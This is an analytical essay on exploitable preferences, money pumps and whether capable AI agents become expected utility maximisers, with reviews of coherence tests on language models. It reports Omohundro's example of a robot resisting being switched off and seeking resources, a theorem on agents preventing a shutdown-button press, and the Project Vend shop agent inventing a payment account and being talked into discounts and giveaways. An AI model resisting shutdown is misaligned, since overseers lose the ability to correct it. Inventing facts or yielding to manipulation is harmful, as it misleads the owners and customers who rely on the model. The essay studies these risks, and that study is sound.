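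Suppose a diner ranks five dishes from best to worst. A waiter offers each of the ten possible pairs ten times, and the diner always takes the better dish. Then the waiter offers all five at once, and the diner takes the worst. Discarding that one choice out of 101 makes the remaining choices consistent. Discarding one choice would also be enough if the diner had taken the second-best dish, although that would be a much smaller mistake.

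Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index distinguishes the two cases. For each possible ranking of the dishes, it counts how many higher-ranked dishes the diner passed over in each choice and averages these counts over all choices. The index is the lowest average any ranking gives. Here the diner's own ranking gives the lowest average, because any other ranking reverses at least one pair and so conflicts with at least ten choices. Taking the worst dish gives an index of 4/101, and taking the second-best gives 1/101. Indices based on prices, including the money pump index, can rate taking the second-best dish as the worse mistake.

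The ranking with the lowest average can also show what the diner really prefers. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that it is the diner's true ranking if, for any two dishes, the diner chooses the better one more often than the worse one across the menus that offer both. Any false ranking has two neighbouring dishes in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the count only for menus that offered both and from which the diner chose one of the two. The diner chose the better one more often, so the exchange lowers the total. Repeating such exchanges leads to the true ranking. The argument fails if the diner often overlooks the best dish on the menu, because a dish the diner rarely notices will look like one the diner dislikes.

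The swaps index comes closer than the money pump index to measuring how badly someone chose, but it counts the better options a person passed over without measuring how much better they were. Passing over a slightly tastier soup counts as much as passing over the only dish that won't cause an allergic reaction. Apesteguia and Ballester also describe a version that can treat options differently, but then, as with guidance value, somebody has to decide which mistakes matter more.

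A person can also score perfectly on all these measures and choose badly. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes a car buyer who considers only automatic cars and always takes the cheapest. This buyer's choices never form a cycle, but the buyer would take a car with a one-star safety rating over a four-star car to save a dollar. A more sensible rule ignores price differences under $1,000 and then takes the safer car, unless the ratings are within a star of each other. Suppose the buyer has to compare these three automatic cars two at a time:

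| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who follows the sensible rule picks A over B and B over C, because the cars in each pair differ by less than $1,000 in price and by one and a half stars in safety. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer picks C over A. This buyer has cyclic preferences and is exploitable, but will usually end up with a better car than the buyer who looks only at price.

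A buyer who worked out exactly how many dollars each star was worth could be consistent and choose well. But people who don't have the time or ability to do this need a quick rule, and they can sometimes make better decisions by adopting one that makes them more exploitable. Using different rules for different situations can also improve their decisions while making them more exploitable, since the rules may give conflicting answers to similar questions.

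### Training models against a trader

Dragonevskiy tested the effect of training a language model to be less exploitable. The first experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. In four runs, the training rewarded only correct answers to factual questions. In four others, it also penalised the model by the profit an ideal trader could make by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats. A second experiment added a calibration term, which penalised the squared difference between the model's credence and the truth on claims with known answers. It used ten runs of each kind and gave the trader's profit less weight.

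The table shows averages over the runs. The loss per dollar staked is for bets on a claim and its negation that the model had not seen in training. For the reasoning questions, the model had to work out what followed from a chain of comparisons.

| Training | Exploitable loss | Facts correct | Reasoning questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts only, first experiment | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
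| Facts and trader, first experiment | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, second experiment | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, trader and calibration, second experiment | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

In the first experiment, training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but also more exploitable. Adding the trader almost eliminated the exploitable loss, but half of the runs collapsed and did no better than chance on the reasoning questions. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, both of them easy ways to avoid a Dutch book. In one, the model gave every claim a credence of 0.5. In the other, its credences were extreme and consistent with one another but had little to do with the truth.

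With the calibration term, eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability, and one of the other two only just missed it. In four further runs that kept the trader's original weight, the model got 95 per cent of the reasoning questions right on average. The calibration term may not account for all of these results, because the second experiment also involved saving several versions of the model during each run and keeping the one that did best on a separate test.

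The successful runs show that a model can become far less exploitable without becoming less accurate, but they give little evidence that lower exploitability makes it more accurate. Compared with training on facts alone, exploitable loss fell by a factor of nearly 200, while the share of correct facts rose by less than two percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. The calibration term rewards accuracy directly, so it could have produced that small gain by itself. So although more coherent models tend to forecast better, making a model more coherent doesn't necessarily improve its forecasts.

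Dragonevskiy also moved the untrained model's credences to the nearest coherent ones. This raised the share of correct answers from 53 to 61 per cent on pairs consisting of a claim and its negation, but lowered it from 50 to 47 per cent on pairs consisting of two wordings of the same claim.

The lower share doesn't contradict De Bona and Staffel's guarantee, which concerns penalties such as the Brier score, not the number of correct answers. Suppose a model gives a true claim credence 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another. Moving both to 0.4 improves the average Brier score from 0.40 to 0.36. But if any credence above 0.5 counts as a "yes", the model had one right answer before and now has none. Counting correct answers is like judging the model on a single decision with a threshold of 0.5, and a change that helps on average across thresholds can still make that decision worse.

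A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, already seemed almost perfectly coherent before any of this training. Its median exploitable loss was 0.0001 per dollar over the main tests, which used one question format at a time. But for each kind of question, at least nine tenths of its credences were above roughly 0.95 or below 0.05. The tests included claims about invented things, for which a reasonable credence would often be near 0.5. Like the host who was certain of one imagined guest list, the model may have been coherent mainly because it was overconfident.

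The larger model was also inconsistent when a trader could buy a claim in one question format and sell it in another. More than one claim in eight then yielded a sure profit of over 25 cents per dollar staked. Its contradictions were concentrated in questions about mountain heights and river lengths, with few about capital cities. Another small model, SmolLM3-3B, looks worse by exploitable loss alone, with a higher median loss of 0.019 per dollar in the main tests, but it was much more confident about real things than about invented ones.

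## The argument that AI agents must repair exploitable preferences

Dragonevskiy's models became less exploitable because the training penalised exploitability. Some writers on AI expect any sufficiently capable agent to become less exploitable too, because an agent that can lose money or time for nothing is worse at achieving its goals. They conclude that advanced AI agents will act as expected utility maximisers.

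### From a sure loss to a utility function

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument. Economists had derived expected utility theory from axioms they thought a rational agent should accept. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) thought it hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history would obey any particular list of axioms, and more convincing to show that breaking them wastes resources. Everything an agent does takes space, time, matter and usable energy. Omohundro called a flaw a vulnerability if it uses these up with no benefit by the agent's own standards. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences between three cities could drive all day and end up where it started.

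In the paper behind that talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro concluded that self-improvement leads AI systems to the same architecture, the expected utility maximiser of John von Neumann's economics. Yudkowsky (2017) argues similarly in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that if we can't interpret an agent as maximising expected utility, it must be passing up another strategy that would serve it strictly better.

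The argument has five steps:

1. An agent whose preferences violate any axiom of expected utility theory is exploitable.
2. Exploitation costs the agent resources that it could have used for its goals.
3. A capable agent, or whoever develops it, will notice the faults that make it exploitable.
4. The agent or its developers will repair these faults until none are left.
5. The agent will then satisfy all the axioms, so it will act as an expected utility maximiser.

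Step 1 uses exploitability only as a yes-or-no test, and step 2 treats it as a harm. Step 4 comes closest to treating it as a measure, because it holds only if every further reduction in exploitable loss is worth the effort. Otherwise, the repairs will stop while the agent is still incoherent.

Omohundro drew alarming conclusions from the argument. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that wants only to win at chess. It can't win games while it is off, so it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off. It will also try to acquire more resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them.

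### An axiom without a money pump

The philosopher Adam Bales rejects step 1 in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) because nobody has improved on Gustafsson's argument for continuity, in which the agent pays to avoid a tiny risk but suffers no sure loss.

Bales doubts that capable agents will avoid these payments too. Suppose developers build an AI system to promote wellbeing, and it treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of such suffering, however small, and it isn't obvious that this would be a mistake. The system wouldn't be easy to cheat, either. If a stranger promised it something of infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

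This gap weakens the argument only somewhat. Mathematicians have models of choice that don't require continuity, and one could also assume continuity to keep the model simple. But a model with fewer axioms rules out less behavior, so it may be of little use for predicting what an AI agent will do.

### Exploitation that nobody attempts

Bales also argues that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. To exploit an agent, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to do so. If the agent has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only an adversary with access to the mineral can exploit those preferences.

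The best reply is that incoherence can waste resources without an adversary. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If the administrator buys the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, the money saves one life instead of 30, even though nobody has tricked the administrator.

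Bales accepts that ordinary events can cause losses like this. But these losses give an agent reason to repair only the faults that ordinary events are likely to expose. The administrator sets a budget every year, so inconsistent spending will keep causing deaths. A preference cycle among three options that never come up together causes no loss.

Omohundro expected AI systems to repair even the faults that ordinary events never expose. He remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had never met shiny bumpers, so evolution hadn't removed this fault. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would look for its faults in advance and consider every possible situation. This may explain how an AI system could find faults that an animal would keep, but it doesn't show that every fault is worth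 fixing.

*AI prediction case study 5* objects that humans are not expected utility maximisers and don't often try to become more rational, so the pressure towards coherence can't be as general as Omohundro suggests. Omohundro could use the same reasoning to answer that humans can't inspect and rewrite themselves as an AI system might. The human case is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it shows that an agent can be very capable and still incoherent.

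A coherent agent can still lose to a better-informed adversary, and Bales adds that it can also lose to fraud, economic power and threats of force. An adversary that can't find a money pump may use one of these methods instead. In that case, removing the pump saves the agent less than it would have lost to the pump.

Bales also points to successful organisations that stay exploitable. Suppose three company directors rank three plans as follows:

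| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

A board of three directors that decides by majority can have cyclic preferences even if each director's ranking is consistent. This happens when two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Democracies can go through a similar cycle when the government changes. Companies and countries compete hard with one another, yet many still make decisions by voting.

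Bales admits that these examples are far from decisive. They may show that exploitation is rare, or that preventing it requires too great a sacrifice. The board could end its cycles by letting Alice decide everything, but it would lose the judgement of the other two directors. Boards can also protect themselves while giving up less, for example by refusing to reopen a vote. So the examples are better evidence of what agents must give up to be coherent than of whether exploitation is harmful.

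More intelligence may even make coherence harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. An agent that notices more differences between its options can have more detailed preferences, and these can conflict in more ways.

### When a repair is worth its cost

Bales describes three drawbacks of becoming coherent. The first is that effort spent on coherence can't go into other improvements. Developers who want to stop an AI agent from losing money might do better to teach it more about financial markets than to remove the last few cycles in its preferences.

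Removing irrationalities also takes computing power. Working out the expected utility of every action is intractable if the agent distinguishes too many possible states of the world. The agent can use approximations or a coarser picture of the world, but approximations also take computing power, and a coarser picture may leave out something important. Omohundro allowed for this in the 2008 lecture, saying that an agent would want to remove all its irrationalities only if doing so was not too expensive.

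The remaining cost falls on the agent's present preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by $1. It builds a successor that has the first two preferences but, to be consistent, prefers A to C. The successor will then pay, say, 50 cents to swap C for A. By the first agent's standards this is a loss of $1.50, because the successor has given up the better option and paid to do so. Other consistent rankings have similar problems. Unless the successor is indifferent between all three options, it must reverse at least one of the first agent's preferences. (This assumes that the first agent cares about what happens and not about who makes it happen.)

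Putting the costs and benefits together, a repair is worthwhile if:

*chance of exploitation × loss the repair would prevent > cost of finding and changing the fault + value lost by present preferences.*

All the amounts have to cover the same period, and the loss prevented should exclude whatever an adversary would still take by another method. If the fault also wastes resources without an adversary, as in the hospital, that waste belongs on the left-hand side too.

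Suppose a program trades three currencies overnight at inconsistent prices, so that anyone who changes $10,000 through all three and back gains $5. A trader who found this could repeat the trade 10,000 times before staff arrived in the morning and take $50,000. If there is a one in ten chance each night that a trader finds the fault, the expected loss is $5,000 a night. An engineer can find and correct the faulty prices for $1,000, and the owner doesn't care about the old prices for their own sake. The repair is therefore worth making even if the program will run for only one more night.

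In other cases a repair would do more harm than good. Suppose a company's AI agent buys 50 cars a year using the sensible rule described earlier, which ignores small price differences and then takes the safer car. This rule gives the agent some cyclic preferences, so a dealer might charge it $200 a round to swap cars in a circle and make $2,000 over ten rounds before anyone noticed. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a dealer tries this, the expected loss is $20 a year.

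The company could remove the cycles by telling the agent always to buy the cheapest car. Suppose this changed five purchases a year, and each safer car the agent no longer bought would have been worth $300 more to the company, after allowing for its higher price. The repair would then cost $1,500 a year to prevent an expected loss of $20 a year, so it would be a bad idea even if changing the agent were free. The company might avoid the worse purchases by working out exactly how much each safety star is worth, but a $5,000 study to do this would take 250 years to pay for itself.

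Of the two agents, the currency program is the one worth repairing, yet it loses only 0.05 per cent of its money per round, while the car buyer loses about 1 per cent on a $19,000 car. Step 4 therefore doesn't follow, since an agent can have good reason to keep a fault that gives it a higher score.

An agent that does the sums itself has a further problem. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to repair itself:

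- it can detect the fault;
- the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the fault a priority;
- the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent;
- it is able to change its own preferences.

The third condition may not hold. An agent that pays a penny to go round a cycle of trades might conclude that losing the penny was good, because each trade was good. The calculation above needs a common scale for gains and losses, and an agent with cyclic preferences may not have one. The argument is therefore more convincing when the developers make the repairs, since they can measure the agent's losses by their own standards.

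### Changing the behaviour but not the preferences

An agent can often stop a loss without becoming coherent. The company could let its agent keep the sensible rule for choosing cars but forbid it to take back a car it had traded away if that would make the total cost higher than before. This would stop the dealer's cycle without changing any ordinary purchase. If the extra rule cost $50 to add, it would pay for itself in two and a half years.

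Looking ahead is another narrow repair, and it can work for violations of independence. Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether this person gets a prize or nothing. A switch sets the prize to either the certain $1 million or the 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and it starts on the certain $1 million.

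Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the chance of $5 million. If the coin lands on the side that gives a prize, they pay another penny to move it back. Someone who foresaw the second payment would leave the switch alone and lose nothing, though they would still violate independence. *Money pumping* argues more generally that an agent can look ahead and behave as if it satisfied independence in these situations.

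A pump of this kind is also less dangerous than a simple cycle, because the adversary needs a new gamble to start again once the coin has landed, whereas it can repeat a cycle immediately. Narrow repairs against repeatable pumps will therefore often be the most valuable.

However, narrow repairs can fail to stop new attacks. For example, the rule for the car buyer would not stop Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's upfront money pump, in which a foresighted agent pays at the first offer to keep what it already owns. The agent never breaks the rule because it never trades anything away.

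The philosopher Elliott Thornley found a rule that protects against a much larger class of pumps. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he considers agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still prefer neither after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

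An adversary might try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. The owner might accept both trades and end up a dollar poorer, but their preferences don't require them to accept either. Thornley's policy is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. An owner who follows it and has traded the egg for the album will refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar.

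This policy blocks every money pump for completeness. Thornley also argues that it never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows what trades are coming, reasons backward from the end and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent would give up A for a later choice between B and C only if at least one of them was not worse than A. The policy could force the agent to act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and the agent liked C less than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so the agent would not have given up A.

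An agent with this policy can be immune to the money pumps used to argue for completeness and still not be an expected utility maximiser, because expected utility theory requires completeness. Thornley points out that Omohundro overlooked this axiom in his original argument. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Bales suspects that the sure-loss argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict how AI agents will behave, but leaves the question open.

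Thornley's policy has its own drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, so a system that forgets each conversation couldn't follow the policy from one conversation to the next. The agent's choices also depend on its history. Someone who had given up the egg could not trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, although someone with the same preferences who had never owned the egg could.

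Incomplete preferences can also lead to strange choices between gambles. Suppose an agent isn't sure how to compare apples with oranges. It prefers one basket to another only if that basket is better both when an apple is worth three oranges and when an orange is worth three apples. Here are three options, counting the less valuable fruit as one point:

| Option | Value if apples are worth more | Value if oranges are worth more |
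|---|---|---|
| 4 apples and 4 oranges | 16 | 16 |
| 10 apples | 30 | 10 |
| 10 oranges | 10 | 30 |

The agent doesn't prefer either 10 apples or 10 oranges to the mixed basket. But a coin toss between 10 apples and 10 oranges has an expected value of 20 on both scales, so the agent prefers the toss to the basket and will pay to swap.

This violates Negative Dominance, which requires that an agent prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, this principle conflicts with independence. The paper suggests giving up independence. An agent that keeps such incomplete preferences has to give up one of these two attractive principles, even if it never loses money.

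Developers might still want an agent to have preferential gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses Thornley's 2024 theorem about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under assumptions that include transitive preferences and backward induction, an agent that prefers what it expects if nobody presses the button to what it expects if someone does will reliably prevent the press. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a preferential gap between the two prospects.

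Making that agent's preferences complete would leave it either preferring one outcome for the button or indifferent, and any small advantage on one side would turn indifference into a preference. So if a gap in an agent's preferences keeps it from interfering with its shutdown button, developers should count losing that gap as a drawback of repair. A narrow rule against sure losses could let them keep the gap.

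### A pressure towards coherence

Even if an agent became an expected utility maximiser, we could infer nothing about its behaviour from that alone, because any behaviour maximises expected utility under a sufficiently strange utility function. For example, someone who pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple seems to have cyclic preferences, but Bales notes that they might want different foods at different times.

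Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the agent's actual preferences matter, not whether we can invent others that fit its behaviour. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original.

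If the assistant actually wants the user to have money and a good gym membership, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though we could also say that it wanted this exact series of purchases. Grace compares these two possibilities to two couples in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree on where to go. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple is likely to reach an agreement and drive off.

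Grace concludes that incoherence puts pressure on an agent to change but doesn't guarantee that it will become coherent. The pressure can come from the agent itself, from the people and processes that create it, or from competition with more coherent agents. The pressure probably also makes agents pursue their goals more forcefully, because they waste less effort working against themselves. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, but Grace warns that machines have sometimes done quickly what took humans that long.

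This version of the argument is much better. Bales ends up close to it, allowing that AI agents will probably become harder to exploit in situations they often face, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. The repair calculation implies strong pressure on the currency program and very little on the car buyer, so we should expect agents to be coherent about some things and incoherent about others.

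Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he suggests that a very capable AI agent may still look coherent to humans, because its remaining faults will be too subtle for us to find. Expected utility theory would then be a useful model of how the agent deals with people. However, another AI system might find those faults and be able to exploit the agent.

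The strongest support for the argument is that adversaries may become more capable. If AI systems start testing every purchasing agent for cyclic preferences, the car buyer's chance of being exploited might rise from 1 per cent a year to near certainty. Its expected loss would then rise from $20 to about $2,000 a year, more than the $1,500 cost of always buying the cheapest car. Bales notes that an adversary might also obtain an AI agent's source code, which could make some kinds of exploitation easier. Better AI tools should also make it cheaper for developers to find and repair the faults.

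Narrow repair is an alternative to full repair. The $50 rule against taking back traded cars would stop the same cycle without making the company's cars any worse. Narrow rules will become less attractive if adversaries keep finding ways around them, because each new attack will require a new rule. At some point, making the preferences coherent may take less work than continuing to add rules.

But capable adversaries will also be better at deception. Suppose a dealer could make $2,000 from the car buyer's cyclic preferences or $10,000 by faking a car's safety record. The company would do better to spend its money on checking safety records than on fixing the preferences, since a faked record would fool a perfectly coherent agent too.

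## What tests and deployments of language models show

If capable agents tend to lose their exploitable preferences, language models might already show signs of this change. Several groups have tested whether the models' choices fit a single ranking, and the AI company Anthropic has let its model Claude run a small shop.

### One ordering plus noise

A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a single cycle in its choices is weak evidence that its preferences are cyclic. An agent that ranks A above B above C but makes occasional mistakes will sometimes choose C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such mistakes could explain the choices of seven open-weight models.

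Chawla and colleagues had each model compare every pair of items on four lists of 50. The model had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, or which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers asked every question repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that a model with one ordering gives each item a hidden score and adds a random error to it, drawn from the same distribution for every item. If such a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because A and C are at least as far apart in score as B and C. If it chooses A over C only 60 per cent of the time, it falls short by 0.2. They averaged these shortfalls over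 all triples of items, then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the best-fitting single ordering to see how large the average shortfall would be by chance.

In nearly every combination of model and list, the real average was too large to be consistent with a single ordering. This also held within each wording and order taken separately, in all 27 combinations with reported results, out of a possible 28. GPT-OSS 20B's choices, for example, fit no single ordering, because it would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

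That example is a cycle, but most shortfalls need not involve one. The model that chooses A over C 60 per cent of the time still usually ranks A above B above C, so an adversary relying on its usual choices could not pump it. The test also rules out only errors that are equally large for every item. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, with bell-shaped errors whose standard deviation is 0.5 for A and B but 5 for C. The model chooses A over B 92 per cent of the time and A over C only 65 per cent of the time, so it falls short by 0.27 even though its scores give a single ordering.

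Chawla and colleagues propose instead that each model has several orderings and uses one of them each time it answers. This could produce a cycle like the one on the board of Alice, Bob and Carol. If a model used each director's ranking a third of the time, it would choose X over Y two thirds of the time, and would choose Y over Z and Z over X just as often.

Researchers fitted a statistical model to language models' choices, allowing up to five orderings of the options and some chance of choosing at random. In most cases it predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. Some of the extra orderings look more like confusion than rival values. For example, Denver ranked third among the 50 cities in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings and 41st in its main one.

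The proposal doesn't explain the results in eight of the 27 combinations, however. The fit found only one ordering in these, although the tests within each wording and order had rejected a single ordering there too. Those rejections must have another cause, perhaps unequal errors.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence against a mixture of orderings. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, were given pairs of short stories in which someone violated a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity in two orders of presentation.

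An ordering can satisfy at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C, and C over A, so in any mixture of orderings the probabilities of these three choices add up to at most 2. Only 13 of the 60 sets met the conditions for a mixture, while in 36 the model's majority choices formed a ranking. Majority choices can form a ranking even when no mixture of orderings fits. If the model chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with 0.9, and C over A with 0.3, its majority choices rank A above B above C, but the three probabilities add up to 2.1.

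Presenting the same two stories in the opposite order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and took the probabilities from the first word or symbol of each answer, so models that think before answering might do better.

### Whether larger models are more coherent

The best-known evidence for coherence comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences. Among the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

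Mazeika and colleagues use a utility function in which the amount of random error can differ between outcomes. Chawla and colleagues name this work as a target, but their test doesn't refute it, because the test rules out only random error that is the same size for every outcome.

Even if fewer than 1 per cent of triples are cyclic, an adversary can still have many cycles to exploit. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of even 0.1 per cent would mean some 20,700 cycles, and a money pump needs only one. But the rate does not measure how much anyone could earn from these cycles, many of which might consist of near-ties for which the model would pay almost nothing.

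Averaging may also make the models look more coherent than they are. Mazeika and colleagues combined each model's answers to a question asked in both orders. When Wasson and colleagues averaged their 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. But Wasson and colleagues' averages also mixed different levels of severity, so they don't show how much Mazeika and colleagues' result depends on averaging.

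Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a different test on some of the same outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. As the versions become more attractive, a coherent model should never choose them less often over the same alternative. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences of seven versions met this condition.

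Larger models did not reliably do better. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25 per cent of the time, the middle one 54 per cent and the largest 41 per cent. Reasoning raised these figures to 58, 74 and 59 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80 per cent. However, reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80 to 71 per cent.

This test is very strict, because one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. If each of the six steps independently had a 92 per cent chance of going the right way, only 61 per cent of sequences would pass. A dip can also occur without a cycle of preferences. A model that chooses the plain version over some alternative 95 per cent of the time and the improved version 90 per cent of the time is inconsistent, but it still usually prefers both to the alternative. The result is good evidence that the models' values are not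 fully consistent, but much weaker evidence that anyone could profit from the inconsistency.

Models do better when the options can be compared on a few numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk, and found almost no violations of transitivity. The strength of the models' preferences was less stable, and could change when an option moved to another place on the list or when a third investment was added that was plainly worse than one of the others. These changes mattered only when the model was close to indifferent.

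A model's consistent ranking of outcomes may also have little to do with what the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings passed checks for transitivity and correctly predicted 94 per cent of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and other texts after being promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition.

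Other models judged the texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised. They preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The writers could do better, since the judges preferred texts written after an explicit appeal for effort 77 per cent of the time. The promises did affect the writers, because the prospect of funding something harmful made their texts worse.

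Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between models' preferences and their behaviour. In response to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. But naming a favourite resembles ranking much more than working harder for it does. If a preference appears only when someone asks about it, an inconsistency in it will hinder the model's ordinary work very little, so there will be little pressure to correct it.

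### How a shop run by Claude lost money

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees and often tried to make it misbehave.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and more branches. The incidents in the two phases fall mostly under three causes:

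| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| False information | Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also believed an employee's unsupported claim that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the shop's chief executive. |
| Persuasion | It gave out discount codes on request, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away goods ranging from crisps to a tungsten cube. |
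| Poor pricing | It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. It failed to take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15. |
| Inconsistent preferences | There was no clear case. It announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. |

The largest drop in the shop's value came when Claudius bought many metal cubes to resell for less than it had paid. Neither report describes a customer leading Claudius through a cycle of trades. Customers had little need to design such a money pump, because asking for a discount was much easier.

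However, the records can't rule out inconsistent preferences. Suppose Claudius bought a cube for $80 and sold it for $60. It may not have known the cost, or it may have thought that pleasing a customer was worth $20. Or it may have preferred the cube to $80, $80 to $60, and $60 to the cube. Only the last explanation involves a cycle, but all three would leave the same entries in the accounts.

To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to show Claudius the cost and offer it both trades again, with no customer to please. If it refused, the original problem was probably ignorance or generosity. In the second phase, Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock, and losing weeks became rare. This suggests ignorance was part of the problem, but the model, the instructions and the other tools had changed too.

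Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led Claudius to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Such a friend can lose money every day and still have coherent preferences. Whether these losses count as exploitation depends on whose standards one uses. The shop's owner was losing money, but the results may have satisfied Claudius's preferences.

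The second phase also shows that preventing one kind of loss can increase others. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it being so generous. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, and Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of it.

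Requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer worked much better, but employees kept finding new tricks. One tried to buy gold bars below their market price, and another nearly got the agents to sign an onion contract that American law forbids.

These reports are weak evidence about how often cycles cost AI agents money in general. The customers were colleagues having fun, the sums were small, and the models were much weaker than the best ones now available. But the reports do show that an agent can lose money in many ways that a measure of inconsistent preferences would miss.

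### Who makes the repairs

People made nearly all the improvements to the shop. They replaced the model, rewrote its instructions and gave it new tools.

Claudius came closest to correcting a costly habit when an employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff a 25 per cent discount although they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have forgotten the plan, because it couldn't access the shop's full history at once and relied on notes. Customers may also have persuaded it to bring the codes back.

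Developers could instead train models to be more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three training penalties, each of which is zero exactly when a model's answers satisfy some standard of rationality. Training with them requires no answer key or human ratings, because a computer can generate the questions and check the model's answers against one another.

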